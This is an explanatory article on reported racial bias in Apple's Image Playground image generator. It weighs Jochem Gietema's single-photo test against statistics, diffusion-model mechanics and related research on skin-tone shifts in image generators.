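# Reported racial bias in Apple's Image Playground image generator

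## What is Image Playground, and how did it make pictures of people in 2024?

Image Playground is Apple's image-generation app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. It is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative AI features, and is unrelated to Playground AI. In February 2025, iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts* covered an experiment by the machine-learning scientist Jochem Gietema. He had given the app a photo of his face, and it produced lighter skin when he added words like "affluent" and darker skin when he added words like "impoverished". The result was notable partly because Apple had limited the app to cartoon-like pictures, which iDownloadBlog took to be a precaution against bias.

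Apple (2024) announced Image Playground on 10 June 2024, promising three drawing styles (Animation, Illustration and Sketch) and saying that the device would create every image. Apple began beta testing iOS 18.2, the iPhone software that included the app, in late October, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.2 with new Apple Intelligence features coming in December, Apple confirms* (2024). A public beta with a waiting list followed in November, and Axios' *Apple Intelligence's images* describes using it. The general release came on 11 December 2024, in iOS 18.2 and the matching iPad and Mac updates. Apple's announcement that day (Apple, 2024) offered Animation and Illustration and said Sketch would follow in the coming months. The app carried a beta label, and Intego, a Mac security company, noted a warning at the bottom of the app's window that Image Playground "may create unexpected results".

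### One picture from start to finish

To make a cartoon of herself as a chef, a user must first have named her face in the Photos app, because Image Playground lists only the people she has named there. She then taps a headshot icon and picks herself, according to SlashGear's *Image Playground App On iPhone*. iGeeksBlog's *How to Use Apple Image Playground to Create AI Art on iPhone* explains that the app then shows her several ready-made renderings, made from different photos of her in the library. She starts from one of these or selects another photo. Either way, the likeness is based on a single photograph, the source photo.

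Next she builds the prompt that steers the picture. She can type a description, tap Apple's suggestions for themes, costumes, accessories and places, or mix the two, up to six additions in all. The app generates new images each time she adds or removes something. Apple's *New features available with iOS 18* (2024), a feature list from that September, calls these images "quick previews" and says the app renders only the chosen one in more detail and at higher resolution. She also picks a style. Animation gives a modern 3D look, and Illustration uses simple shapes and flat blocks of colour. Then she swipes through the images and taps Done on the one she likes.

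If a word in the prompt does change someone's skin tone in the picture, that person may not have typed it. According to the same feature list, the app can suggest concepts based on the current Messages conversation or on the user's notes. Other apps can also supply words. In *Platforms State of the Union*, Apple's June 2024 talk for developers, the presenter Leslie Ikemoto wrote a default description into a sample app for its users to edit.

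Users swipe through a set of candidate pictures and choose which to save. This matters to anyone judging the app from screenshots, because a saved picture doesn't show whether the skin came out light in one candidate and dark in the next.

### Why two photos of one person give two likenesses

The app bases each likeness on a single photo. MacRumors' *Everything You Need to Know About Image Playground*, a guide since updated for later versions, explains that the likeness takes on that photo's angle, lighting and look, which averaging many photos might have evened out. The guide advises users to swipe through their photos until one converts well.

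Lighting makes it hard for software to determine skin tone from a photo. A camera records the light that leaves a face, which depends on the light source as much as on the skin, so the same cheek can look pale under a flash and brown in evening shade. A friend looking at both photos corrects for this without noticing. Software that has only one of them must estimate the skin tone from the pixels, using what it learned about faces and light in training.

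Drawing styles probably make the problem more visible. A photographed face has dozens of shades between highlight and shadow, but a flat-coloured illustration has only a few. One shade from the photo's range has to serve as the skin colour, so a small difference between two source photos can change the colour of the whole face.

Axios noted that the images were largely limited to people's faces, and argued that this narrower frame left fewer chances for bias to appear. The argument is fair for bodies, rooms and surroundings, but it applies much less to skin and hair, which fill most of a picture of a face.

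### The Appearance option

To make a picture of a generic person, the user chooses Appearance from the same menu that lists people from the photo library. The technology writer Jason Snell explained this option in *Appearance*, just after the December release. He had first missed it and complained that the app could not draw generic people. The user picks one of five skin tones and then one of three collections of looks, each shown as a set of thumbnails. Snell mentions no gender labels, but the collections seemed to him to be weighted by gender, with mostly women on the left, men on the right and a mixture in the middle. Apple's September feature list had described the option slightly differently, promising characters defined by gender, skin tone and a short description.

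When Snell swiped through the results from a single collection, he found young women, older women, young men and people of various racial groups. He does not report whether the skin tone he had chosen stayed the same across these images, or whether it changed when he added prompts.

The user picks a generic person's skin tone from a palette, while a likeness starts from whatever the model extracts from the source photo. None of the guides to the 2024 app describes a palette for correcting a likeness's skin tone. An unwanted skin-tone shift, a change in the depicted person's skin that the user did not ask for, is therefore easier to establish for a generic person, because one can compare the picture with the chosen tone. A likeness can be compared only with the person or with the photo, in which lighting affects how the skin looks.

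Image Playground also differs from text-only generators because it can start from a photo of a person. A text-only generator asked for "a rich man" has to choose a skin tone based on its training, since the request doesn't specify one. Image Playground sometimes responded to a text prompt by asking the user to provide a person or pick an appearance, according to SlashGear, and Gietema's pictures started from a photo. If his skin tone changed with the prompt, it did so even though the photo gave evidence of what it was.

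### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Image Playground runs on a diffusion model, a kind of model that makes an image by removing noise step by step. Its training starts from ordinary pictures. A program mixes each picture with random static, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly anything shows through, and a neural network learns to estimate which part of the mixture is static. In the standard recipe

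noisy image = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × static,

where a is 1 for a clean picture and falls towards 0 as the static takes over.

To make a new image, the software runs this backwards. It starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats, often for a few dozen rounds. The early rounds tend to settle the layout and broad areas of colour, and the later ones add detail such as eyelashes and the weave of a collar. *Diffusion Templates* (2026) credits latent diffusion, which applies the same procedure to a compressed version of the image, with making high-quality generation practical at scale.

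Without a prompt, the procedure would produce an arbitrary plausible picture. Text can steer it because the training pictures come with captions. The network receives each noisy image along with its caption, converted to numbers, and learns to use the words when estimating the noise. With "chef" in the prompt, a pale smudge at the top of the frame becomes a hat. Many systems strengthen the effect by making each estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerating the difference. Each word affects the whole picture, so "chef" influences the face as well as the hat.

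Engineers commonly use a photo to steer the same process in one of two ways. They can start from the photo with static mixed in, at some middle value of a, so that its outline and colours survive into the result. The more static they add, the less of the photo remains and the more the result depends on the text. Or they can condense the face into a list of numbers and feed that list to the network in every round, as they do with the text. Apple was familiar with such uses before Image Playground. In its notes on running Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, on its own chips, Apple mentioned image editing and style transfer as well as making pictures from text.

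When the photo and the text description conflict, the result depends on how much weight the designers gave to each. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 states that the photo takes precedence when the description does not match the selected person. This applies to the 2026 version of the app and does not show how the 2024 version handled the same conflict.

### What Apple has published about the 2024 model

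The app used a diffusion model. In the June 2024 developer talk, Sebastien Marineau-Mes of Apple said that the company had prepared one for generating images on the device, with "adapters for different styles and Genmoji" (Apple's custom emoji). An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a large base model to specialise it for one job. The security firm Trail of Bits read Apple's architecture slide the same way. Its *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024) describes one base image model with a selection of adapters that control the style, and compares an adapter to a list of changes against the original weights. If that reading is right, Animation and Illustration shared most of their weights, and a fault in the base model could appear in both.

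Beyond this, Apple appears to have published nothing on how the 2024 image model worked. In a technical overview from the same month, Apple (2024) described two language models in some detail, mentioned the diffusion model in half a sentence, and promised more information soon. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a technical report published a year later, covers the next pair of language models. Apple's June 2026 overview does discuss an image model, but it is a new one that runs on servers. Apple has not disclosed the 2024 model's size, its training images, or how it took a face as input. Explanations of its behaviour therefore have to rely on what researchers know about diffusion models in general.

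### Two faults that both go by the name of bias

One complaint about Image Playground is unstable rendering, meaning that it could not keep a person's skin tone consistent. The same man, from the same photo, could come out lighter in one picture and darker in the next, for no reason connected with the prompt's meaning. Gietema described something similar. iDownloadBlog quotes him as writing that in some images his skin darkened and his hair changed "as if Image Playground doesn't know what facial features are present".

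The other complaint is that skin tone changed in line with a social stereotype, lighter for wealth and darker for poverty. For that to happen, the model would have to have learned a link between a social trait and the appearance of a group. iDownloadBlog treats the two complaints as one. Its opening sentence attributes the app's "racial and social biases" to trouble identifying skin tones and hair texture. But that trouble would only make the results vary without a pattern, and wouldn't explain why words for wealth produced lighter faces.

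Users' complaints about age show how loosely people use the word "bias". On the MacRumors forums, a middle-aged user posting as woolypants reported that the app kept adding grey hair and lines to their own face and their wife's, and blamed bias in the training. Another poster in the thread also spoke of bias, but said the app had drawn a middle-aged sibling as a child, made their father older and made their mother younger. These are anecdotes, and neither poster ties the errors to anything in a prompt. If they are accurate, the app consistently aged the couple, while its errors with the other family were closer to random.

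The two faults cause different harms. Unstable rendering produces poor likenesses, and it becomes a racial problem if it happens more often to people with some skin tones than others. Changing someone's skin tone to fit a stereotype would be objectionable even if the app rendered everyone's skin accurately from neutral prompts. The faults may also compound each other, because the prompt's wording can affect skin tone more when the model follows the source photo less closely.

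Repeating each prompt can distinguish unstable skin tones from a stereotype. Running one neutral prompt on one photo twenty times shows how much the skin tone varies. If a prompt about wealth and a prompt about poverty are then run twenty times each, a stereotype appears as a difference between the two groups that is too large for that variation to explain. A single picture for each prompt is not enough, because an app with unstable skin tones and no stereotype would still produce the darker face for "poor" about half the time.

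## What did Jochem Gietema test, and how strong is the evidence?

Jochem Gietema described his experiment on his blog while he led machine-learning science at Onfido, an online identity-verification company that the security company Entrust bought in 2024. Onfido was familiar with bias in face software and had announced an award for its work on reducing algorithmic bias (Onfido, 2020). The earliest known coverage of his post, by iDownloadBlog, appeared on 18 February 2025, ten weeks after Image Playground's public release.

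Gietema gave the app one photo of himself. He first presented 24 images the app made from it, in which the skin and hair varied. He then tried six pairs of contrasting prompts: words for wealth and poverty, skiing and basketball, investment banker and farmer, classical music and rap, ballet and break dance, and a suit and streetwear. The wealth prompt used five adjectives, from "affluent" to "opulent", and the poverty prompt used seven, from "poor" to "disadvantaged", according to the captions iDownloadBlog printed with his pictures.

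According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Apple’s Image Playground Has Racial Bias Issues*, Image Playground gave Gietema lighter skin for investment banker, classical music, ballet and the wealth words, and darker skin for basketball, rap and the poverty words. By implication, skiing and the suit also gave lighter skin, and farmer, break dance and streetwear darker skin, though neither outlet says so. iDownloadBlog adds only that he found similar biases for sports, jobs, music, dance and clothing.

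Gietema also wrote that he could not replicate the results with different photos. This is as important as the pictures, because his whole case for a stereotype is based on a single photo of one man.

### Could chance have produced the pictures?

Gietema did not publish how many images he made for each prompt, and he did not measure skin tone, so nobody can run a statistical test on his results. A hypothetical example can still show how much one photo could establish.

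Suppose Gietema had made four images for "rich" and four for "poor", and the four darkest all came from "poor". There are 70 ways to pick four images out of eight. If the prompt had no effect on skin tone, each set would be equally likely to be the darkest four, so the predicted split would happen by chance 1 time in 70, or about 1.4%. Most researchers would accept that as decent evidence of an effect, but only for that photo. Making 400 images from the same photo would almost rule out chance, but it still wouldn't show whether the effect occurs with other people's photos.

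The figure of 1 in 70 also assumes that Gietema showed every image he made. A tester who tries twenty pairs of prompts with no real effect has about a 25% chance of getting at least one perfect split, and could then publish only that pair. Image Playground makes this selection easy because users save only the candidates they like. iDownloadBlog describes Gietema as using prompts "to try to influence the skin tone", and someone looking for prompts that change skin tone will naturally keep the ones that do. He may well have shown everything, but his readers have no way to tell.

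Gietema reported six pairs of prompts, and all six matched the stereotype. If chance alone decided which prompt in each pair came out darker, that would happen only once in 64 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, provided that he tried only these six pairs and decided beforehand which prompt in each should come out darker. The results all come from one photo, however, and may not hold for others.

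If the 24 images came from neutral prompts, they are the closest thing in the experiment to a control group. Comparing them with the later pictures could have shown whether "rich" lightened his skin, "poor" darkened it, or both. The press accounts describe the skin as lighter or darker without specifying a baseline.

Some of the pairs are also better tests of racial bias than others. An illustrator might reasonably draw a farmer with a tan, or a skier with light from the snow on his face, and neither choice has much to do with race. A dark suit can make a face look paler than it is. The wealth and poverty words are least affected by this problem, since they do not imply any particular weather. Even so, an image generator might depict poverty in drab, shadowy colours, which would also darken the face.

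Researchers who study other image generators deal with some of these problems by measuring skin colour. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2026) measured it for 93 stigmatised identities in three versions of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion XL produced skin that was 13.53% darker and 23.76% less red than the earlier versions did. Someone who judges by eye that a face looks "darker" cannot separate those two changes or say how large either one is.

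A measured test can also use human raters. The 2024 protocol *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* uses sets of 100 images, three raters and a published skin-tone scale. It applies a chi-square test, which checks whether ratings differ between groups by more than chance would explain. Raters of Gietema's pictures would ideally see only cropped faces, without the prompts, because a person who knows that a picture came from the word "destitute" may perceive the skin as darker.

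### Why did other photos not show the effect?

Gietema's failure to replicate his results has at least two plausible explanations. The original pattern may have been a fluke, since the app's skin tones varied anyway. Or the prompts may have had a real effect that depended on the photo. For instance, if the lighting in the first photo left his skin tone unclear, the prompts would have had more influence on the skin tone in the generated image.

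Something like the photo-dependent case happened with Playground AI, which is unrelated to Image Playground. It had turned an Asian student's face white when she asked for a professional portrait, and its chief executive dismissed her complaint by asking whether one roll of a die proves the die is loaded. In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, Luu, who is Vietnamese, responded by running nearly the same prompt on two photos of himself. From a winter photo in which his skin was light, the app usually gave him a white face and sometimes an ethnically ambiguous one. From a summer photo in which his skin was darker, it generally made him look South Asian or African, occasionally Chinese, and never Vietnamese.

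A tester who had tried only the summer photo would have reported that the whitening did not replicate, even though the app was still getting Luu's ethnicity wrong. The comparison is limited because Luu displays only a dozen images of himself, he measured nothing, and Playground AI is a different system from Image Playground. Still, it shows that changing the source photo can reverse the direction of an error, so a failed replication does not necessarily mean that the first result was noise.

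How much a failed replication rules out depends on the number of photos, and Gietema published no figure for that either. Suppose, again hypothetically, that he tried ten other photos and none showed the effect. If a share p of all photos were susceptible, the chance that ten photos picked at random would all miss it is

(1 − p)¹⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. Ten photos without an effect would therefore be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an effect in up to about 26% of photos. With only three photos the limit would be 63%. It would take about a hundred to bring it down to 3%.

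This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence from the failed replication. It treats the ten photos as a random sample of the photos people use, which pictures from one man's library would not be. It also assumes that the tester would notice the effect wherever it existed, but a tester could easily miss a moderate effect with only a handful of images for each prompt, especially since skin tones in the app's images varied anyway.

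The failed replication is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the app changed everybody's skin tone to fit a stereotype, but only weak evidence against the claim that it did so for some photos. To settle the matter, a tester would have to treat each photo, rather than each generated image, as one observation. For example, the tester could use one photo each of twenty people, make ten images for "rich" and ten for "poor" from each photo, and count the people whose skin was darker on average in the "poor" images. If the words had no effect, that count would be fifteen or more only about 2% of the time.

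### What did other users see?

Nobody appears to have published a test of that kind on Image Playground. Staff at the technology site Gadgets 360 reportedly saw no such bias when they tried the app. That report is second-hand and doesn't indicate how many photos or prompts they used. By the arithmetic above, a test on a few colleagues' photos could easily miss an effect. Three months before the coverage of Gietema's test, Axios published a review based on a couple of days with the beta. Its reviewer found the results "shallow and soulless" and mentioned no change in anyone's skin tone. But the review describes cheerful pictures, such as a mother-in-law in a party hat, so the reviewer probably didn't try prompts like "penniless".

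The user complaint most similar to Gietema's is about backgrounds, not race. In *Image Playground App Bug* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum from 15 February, an iPhone owner wrote that changing the theme also changed the person, even though the source photo was the same. If the post is accurate, almost any change to the prompt could change the face, and a tester who compared one picture for "skiing" with one for "basketball" would nearly always find some difference to explain.

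Another user, NAVYGUYKEVIN (2025), complained in *Incorrect image while using Image Playground* that the app kept giving him puffy hair instead of the buzzcut in his photo. A reply from April 2025, within four months of the app's release, quotes Apple's help text, which said that the photo takes precedence over a description that doesn't match it. Apple's current help page, *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, keeps that rule.

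The rule is consistent with what Gietema reported. In the 2025 text, Apple's example of a mismatch was a description that used a different name from the one in Photos. The word "poor" doesn't conflict with a photo of a man's face, so the app could give the photo priority whenever the two conflict and still let the word affect how it drew him.

Another user typed "US Marine Corps" and got a Chinese military uniform, according to *Playground app only shows Chinese uniforms* (2025), a support-forum post from March that drew no replies. The grey hair and lines that woolypants complained about came from the Sketch and Illustration styles. Someone replying in that thread guessed that Apple had skewed the results on purpose because it expected young people to show the app off to older relatives. These complaints are anecdotes, and none mentions skin tone. They make it more believable that the app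 often got people wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely post on support forums about pictures that came out well.

### How did the press report the test?

iDownloadBlog's article opens with the statement that the app "suffers from clear racial and social biases", and Attack of the Fanboy's headline is just as general. Neither article mentions that Gietema could not replicate the results with other photos. A reader of either one would reasonably conclude that anybody who typed "rich" could expect lighter skin, which is the very claim that his own follow-up undermined.

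Attack of the Fanboy also added a claim that the app struggles with skin tones and hair textures "especially for people with darker skin". Gietema's test could not have shown this, because all the pictures he compared were of himself. The claim may be true, but checking it would take photos of people with a range of skin tones and a count of how often the app got each of them wrong. The article cites "RPP" rather than Gietema's blog, so the claim may have come from another outlet's summary.

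The press also changed the account of why the app drew cartoons. The Axios reviewer had credited the cartoon and illustration styles with ruling out convincing deepfakes, and had based a separate argument about bias on the narrow framing. Both points were the reviewer's own analysis, and Gietema repeated them in his post as safety features. iDownloadBlog then merged the two, telling readers that the app "can only create faces in cartoony styles to minimize any biases", as though Apple had given that reason.

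## Why would a word about wealth or sport change someone's skin tone?

A diffusion model learns a word like "affluent" from pictures whose captions contain it or something similar. If those pictures showed yachts, suits and mostly light-skinned people, the word makes all three more likely to appear in an image, even if no caption mentioned race. Nothing in the training marks the suit as a sign of wealth and the skin tone as irrelevant. Similarly, if most captioned photos of basketball show Black players and most photos of skiing show white people, the model links each sport to a skin tone as well as to a ball or snow. This kind of learned link between a social trait and a group's appearance is a stereotyped association.

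Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, documented such links in an early version of Stable Diffusion, and Gietema cited their work in his post. They generated 100 images for each prompt. "A photo of the face of a poor person" produced faces with dark skin, and asking for "a white poor person" still produced mostly darker-skinned faces, some now with blue eyes. Software developers appeared white in 99% of images, while 56% of American software developers identify as white. The 99% figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on a program that had to classify every face as white, Black or Asian.

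Their comparison of cooks and chefs shows that the model was not just copying who does which job. In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, but the model made most cooks non-white and under-represented non-white chefs. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the model's errors followed this difference in pay and prestige.

Developers can counteract an association, but they have to anticipate it. Bianchi and colleagues found that OpenAI's safeguards made DALL·E show a range of skin tones for job prompts, but it still drew a shabbier house for an African man than for an American man. Google made the opposite error in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range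 of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

### How guidance enlarges an association

Most image generators use a technique called guidance to exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes to each noise estimate. They multiply that difference by a number called the guidance scale. A higher scale makes pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less, but it also amplifies any other associations a word in the prompt has, including any with skin tone.

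In theory, guidance at scale w produces each picture in proportion to

p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w,

where p(picture) is how often the model would draw that picture without a prompt, and p(prompt | picture) is how likely the prompt is, given the picture. Suppose a model with no prompt draws light-skinned and dark-skinned people equally often, and "affluent" is twice as likely for the light-skinned ones. At w = 1 it would draw two light-skinned people for every dark-skinned one. At w = 3 the ratio would be 8 to 1, and at w = 7 it would be 128 to 1.

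Real models also shift, but less than that. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, a recent openly available model, the share of women in an occupation varied across those scales by an average of 15.9 percentage points. In Stable Diffusion 3, the racial make-up varied by 20.2 points on their measure. Most of the change came at low scales, so turning guidance down slightly from its usual setting would probably have little effect.

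With a source photo, the software has two inputs to weigh. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, gave what is now the standard formula:

estimate = e(∅, ∅) + s_I × [e(photo, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T × [e(photo, text) − e(photo, ∅)]

Here e is the network's estimate of the noise in the half-finished picture. The parentheses list the network's inputs, and ∅ marks an input left blank. The photo weight, s_I, multiplies the change that the photo makes to the estimate. The text weight, s_T, multiplies the further change that the text makes when the photo is already included. Brooks and colleagues ran their comparisons with a text weight of 7.5 and photo weights between 1.0 and 2.2. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026), which describes Pinterest's image generator, gives the same formula. Pinterest runs versions of it that need less computation, and a scale of 7 worked best for general image editing.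 Nobody has shown that Apple uses this formula.

A toy example treats the estimates as skin lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The photo alone gives 60, adding "affluent" gives 62, and adding "poor" gives 58. Few people would notice that 4-point gap in a cartoon. With a photo weight of 1 and a text weight of 7, "affluent" gives 60 + 7 × 2 = 74 and "poor" gives 60 − 7 × 2 = 46. The gap is now 28 points, roughly the difference between a pale face and a brown one.

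A real gap would not grow exactly sevenfold, because the software repeats the calculation over many rounds, each starting from an altered picture, and some systems rescale the result. Within a single round, though, the gap depends only on the text weight and on how much the two words differ *given the photo*, because the photo weight cancels out when you subtract the "poor" estimate from the "affluent" one. If a photo leaves little doubt about the skin tone, the words might differ by only half a point, which a text weight of 7 would turn into a gap of 3.5 points.

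### How researchers measure skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale, the oldest in common use, sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun, but covers light skin better than dark. Many researchers now prefer the Monk scale, which has ten reference shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). A rater picks the shade closest to the face.

Software can instead calculate the individual typology angle, or ITA, from the colour of the pixels:

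ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*),

where L* is lightness from 0 to 100 and b* runs from blue to yellow. The result is in degrees, and a higher figure means lighter skin. The steps are uneven. With b* at 18, going from a lightness of 50 to 54 adds about 12.5 degrees, while going from 70 to 74 adds about 5, so the same brightening registers as a larger change on brown skin than on pale skin.

All of these scales run from light to dark. Sony AI points out that developers checking for bias have looked only at that dimension, often as a proxy for race, even though people of very different backgrounds can have the same skin colour. Wilson and colleagues also measured hue, and they added wording about lighting and background to their prompts because both affect how dark a face looks.

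People are not very good at judging skin tone by eye. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, asked 60 volunteers to rate photos of people whose Monk shade was already known. The volunteers were off by 1.46 shades on average, compared with 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Anyone comparing Gietema's pictures by eye should expect errors of about 1.5 shades.

### What happens when the generator has only words

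Maurya and colleagues also ran the closest recent test of Gietema's wealth prompts. They asked three commercial generators for ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, describing each person as either "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Each request had a basic version and a stricter one that specified a neutral expression and a plain background. GPT-5 mini then rated the 2,515 usable portraits on the Monk scale.

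The low-income faces were darker than the high-income ones in all three generators, by 1.61 shades in OpenAI's, 1.54 in Google's and 0.79 in xAI's. Overall, 96.4% of the high-income faces fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. Both groups contained the same occupations, so the jobs cannot explain the difference. The stricter prompts may have narrowed the gap slightly, but the change was within the margin of error.

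The skin tone rating is the weak point in this evidence. GPT-5 mini rated portraits with the clothes visible, so if it has the same stereotype as the image generator, it might score a face above a worn collar as darker. Maurya and colleagues had also checked its accuracy on real photographs, not generated ones. Still, a gap of a shade and a half seems too large to attribute to the rater alone, and it also appeared in portraits with plain backgrounds.

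The experiment makes it quite believable that a generator from around the same time as Image Playground would link wealth with light skin. But the generators in the experiment, unlike Image Playground, had no photo to work from.

### What happens when there is also a photo

In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) tested how much a starting photo limits such an association. They took 25 photos each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and had Stable Diffusion turn the people into doctors and chief executives, then into dishwashers and fast-food workers. They also varied the edit strength, which sets how much noise the software adds to the photo before editing it. Much of the photo remains at 0.6, and almost none remains at 1.0. The default is 0.8.

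Subtracting their low-paid results from their high-paid ones shows how much lighter the same people came out in the better-paid jobs, in degrees of ITA:

| People in the photos | Strength 0.6 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| White women | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| White men | −2.5 | −5.0 | 7.6 |

At full strength, the better-paid version had lighter skin in all four groups. At the default strength, this was also true for Black people, but white women showed no such pattern and the better-paid version of white men was darker. Each figure comes from only 50 edits and is given without a margin of error, so the small differences may be due to chance. The overall trend is clearer than any single figure. The less of the photo the software kept, the more the job affected skin tone.

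Black people's skin also became lighter in the low-paid jobs, by more than 20 degrees at full strength. This general drift towards light skin is separate from the effect of pay, and newer editors show it too. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three recent editors 84 portraits and 20 prompts, none of which mentioned race or skin tone. The editors produced 5,040 results, and each lightened the skin in 62–71% of its own. The share was 72–75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for white people.

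These percentages come from AI raters. Thirty people who rated a sample confirmed the racial difference but saw less lightening overall. Each racial group had only 12 portraits, so the result depends on a few faces, no matter how many times the editors redrew them.

Seo and colleagues used prompts for a senior executive, a cleaner and a person receiving free food, and found lightening across prompt categories. If this were the app's only fault, it would have lightened Gietema's skin for both "affluent" and "poor", so it could explain his lighter results but not his darker ones.

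*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) is more reassuring. Most of the models it covers performed most kinds of edit about equally well across skin tones, but they made more unrequested changes when the person was male, especially if he had dark skin. This is compatible with Seo and colleagues' findings, since an editor can add a requested hat equally well to everyone and still alter some faces more than others.

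### Rona Wang and the single picture

The best-known case involving a real person's photo is also a single picture. On 14 July 2023 Rona Wang, an Asian American who had recently graduated from MIT, uploaded a photo of herself in a red MIT sweatshirt to Playground AI. Her prompt was "Give the girl from the original photo a professional linkedin profile photo", according to Business Insider's *An Asian MIT student asked AI to turn an image of her* (2023). The result was nearly identical to the original, but with lighter skin and blue eyes.

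Wang told The Boston Globe that the result might have been a blip, or that the training photos of "professional" people might have been mostly white (*An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'*, 2023). Suhail Doshi, the company's founder, replied within two hours that the models would "pick any generic thing based on the prompt" and could not preserve a face's identity. He said the company was unhappy with the result and hoped to solve the problem. He declined the newspaper's interview request and sent his question about the die instead.

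Doshi was right that one picture cannot show how often something happens. A randomly chosen user's picture would be some evidence, because if Playground AI changed a person's apparent race in fewer than 1 in 20 edits, that user would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing it on a given try. But Wang made the news because of the picture she got, and with enough users even a rare fault will eventually produce one like it.

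Luu's repeated attempts with his own face showed that Wang's result was not a one-off. He also describes a test in which Rob Ricci asked for LinkedIn pictures of professors in various fields. Only one or two people in the 28 images for the first seven fields were not white. These samples are small, but they support Doshi's first reply better than his second. The generic professional was white, and the software made people's faces look whiter.

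Some commenters defended the result by saying that the average professional photo shows a white person. Luu replied that this explains the fault but doesn't excuse it. He argued that customers would call a garage's booking system broken if it turned every appointment into an oil change because oil changes are the most common request.

### Three explanations for an effect in one photo

Gietema's pictures have at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

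The simplest explanation is a stereotyped association between such words and skin tone, strong enough to change the skin whatever the photo shows. If so, most photos should show a difference in skin tone between "affluent" and "poor", and rerunning them should produce it again. Gietema could not get the effect from other photos, which counts against this explanation.

Another possibility is that the model links these words to skin tone more weakly, and the link mattered only because the lighting in his photo left his skin tone unclear. Guidance would then have enlarged the difference between the words' effects. If so, the words should repeatedly produce different skin tones with the original photo, but little or no difference with evenly lit ones.

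Other systems do confuse lighting with skin tone. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) describes a model that transfers one person's face into a picture of someone else. When the model copies the lighting of that picture, it also copies part of the other person's skin tone. Its results were lighter than that picture in 88% of cases, by 7.8 points of lightness on average, while three rival systems stayed within 1 point. In *True to Tone?* (2026), Schneider, Menezes and colleagues extracted skin tones from face photos to colour virtual humans, and the errors were consistently larger for darker skin. Uncertainty about skin tone may therefore affect darker-skinned users more.

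An experiment by Seo and colleagues also fits this explanation. For one of the editors, they added a description of the person's skin, hair and features to the start of the prompt. On their five-point scale, unwanted changes of race fell by 1.48 points for Black people and by 0.06 for white people, who already had few such changes. The requested edits were also somewhat weaker. When the prompt states the skin tone, its other words have less influence on it, though Seo and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the unwanted changes.

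The remaining explanation is that skin tone varied randomly between images and Gietema kept the ones that fit the stereotype. If so, the difference between prompts should disappear when someone reruns them on the original photo and keeps every image.

The effect appeared with one photo but not with others, and it matched the stereotype in all six pairs of prompts. The best explanation seems to be that the photo was ambiguous, though this is an inference from how other models behave and nobody has tested it on Image Playground. If Gietema discarded many images, his choice of which ones to show would explain the results almost as well. Rerunning his original photo on a device that still has the 2024 software would distinguish between these explanations.

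## What did Apple do to prevent bias, and can outsiders check it?

When Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, it published four principles for developing AI. One was to represent users authentically, and under it Apple promised to "work continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". Apple repeated the promise in 2025 and in June 2026. The promise applies to all of Apple's AI tools and includes no specific steps for pictures of people.

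Apple's executives said they limited the app to drawings to avoid deepfakes, while reporters linked the limit to bias. "You don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes," said John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of machine learning, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks*. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, added that Apple wanted no confusion about whether a picture was real.

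### From cartoons to photorealism

Giannandrea had said there was no reason to offer photorealism "in the first version", which left Apple free to add it later. iOS 26, released in September 2025, still had no photorealistic style of Apple's own. It let users adjust the expression and hairstyle of a likeness. It also added ChatGPT styles, which can't be used to test Apple's image model because they use OpenAI's.

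The larger change came with iOS 27 in autumn 2026. According to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026), the new app can produce virtually any style, including photorealistic images. Its model runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests too heavy for the device. Apple says the system does not store user data. Apple had promised in 2024 that the device would create every image, and Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that image generation still ran on the device in macOS 15.4, from spring 2025.

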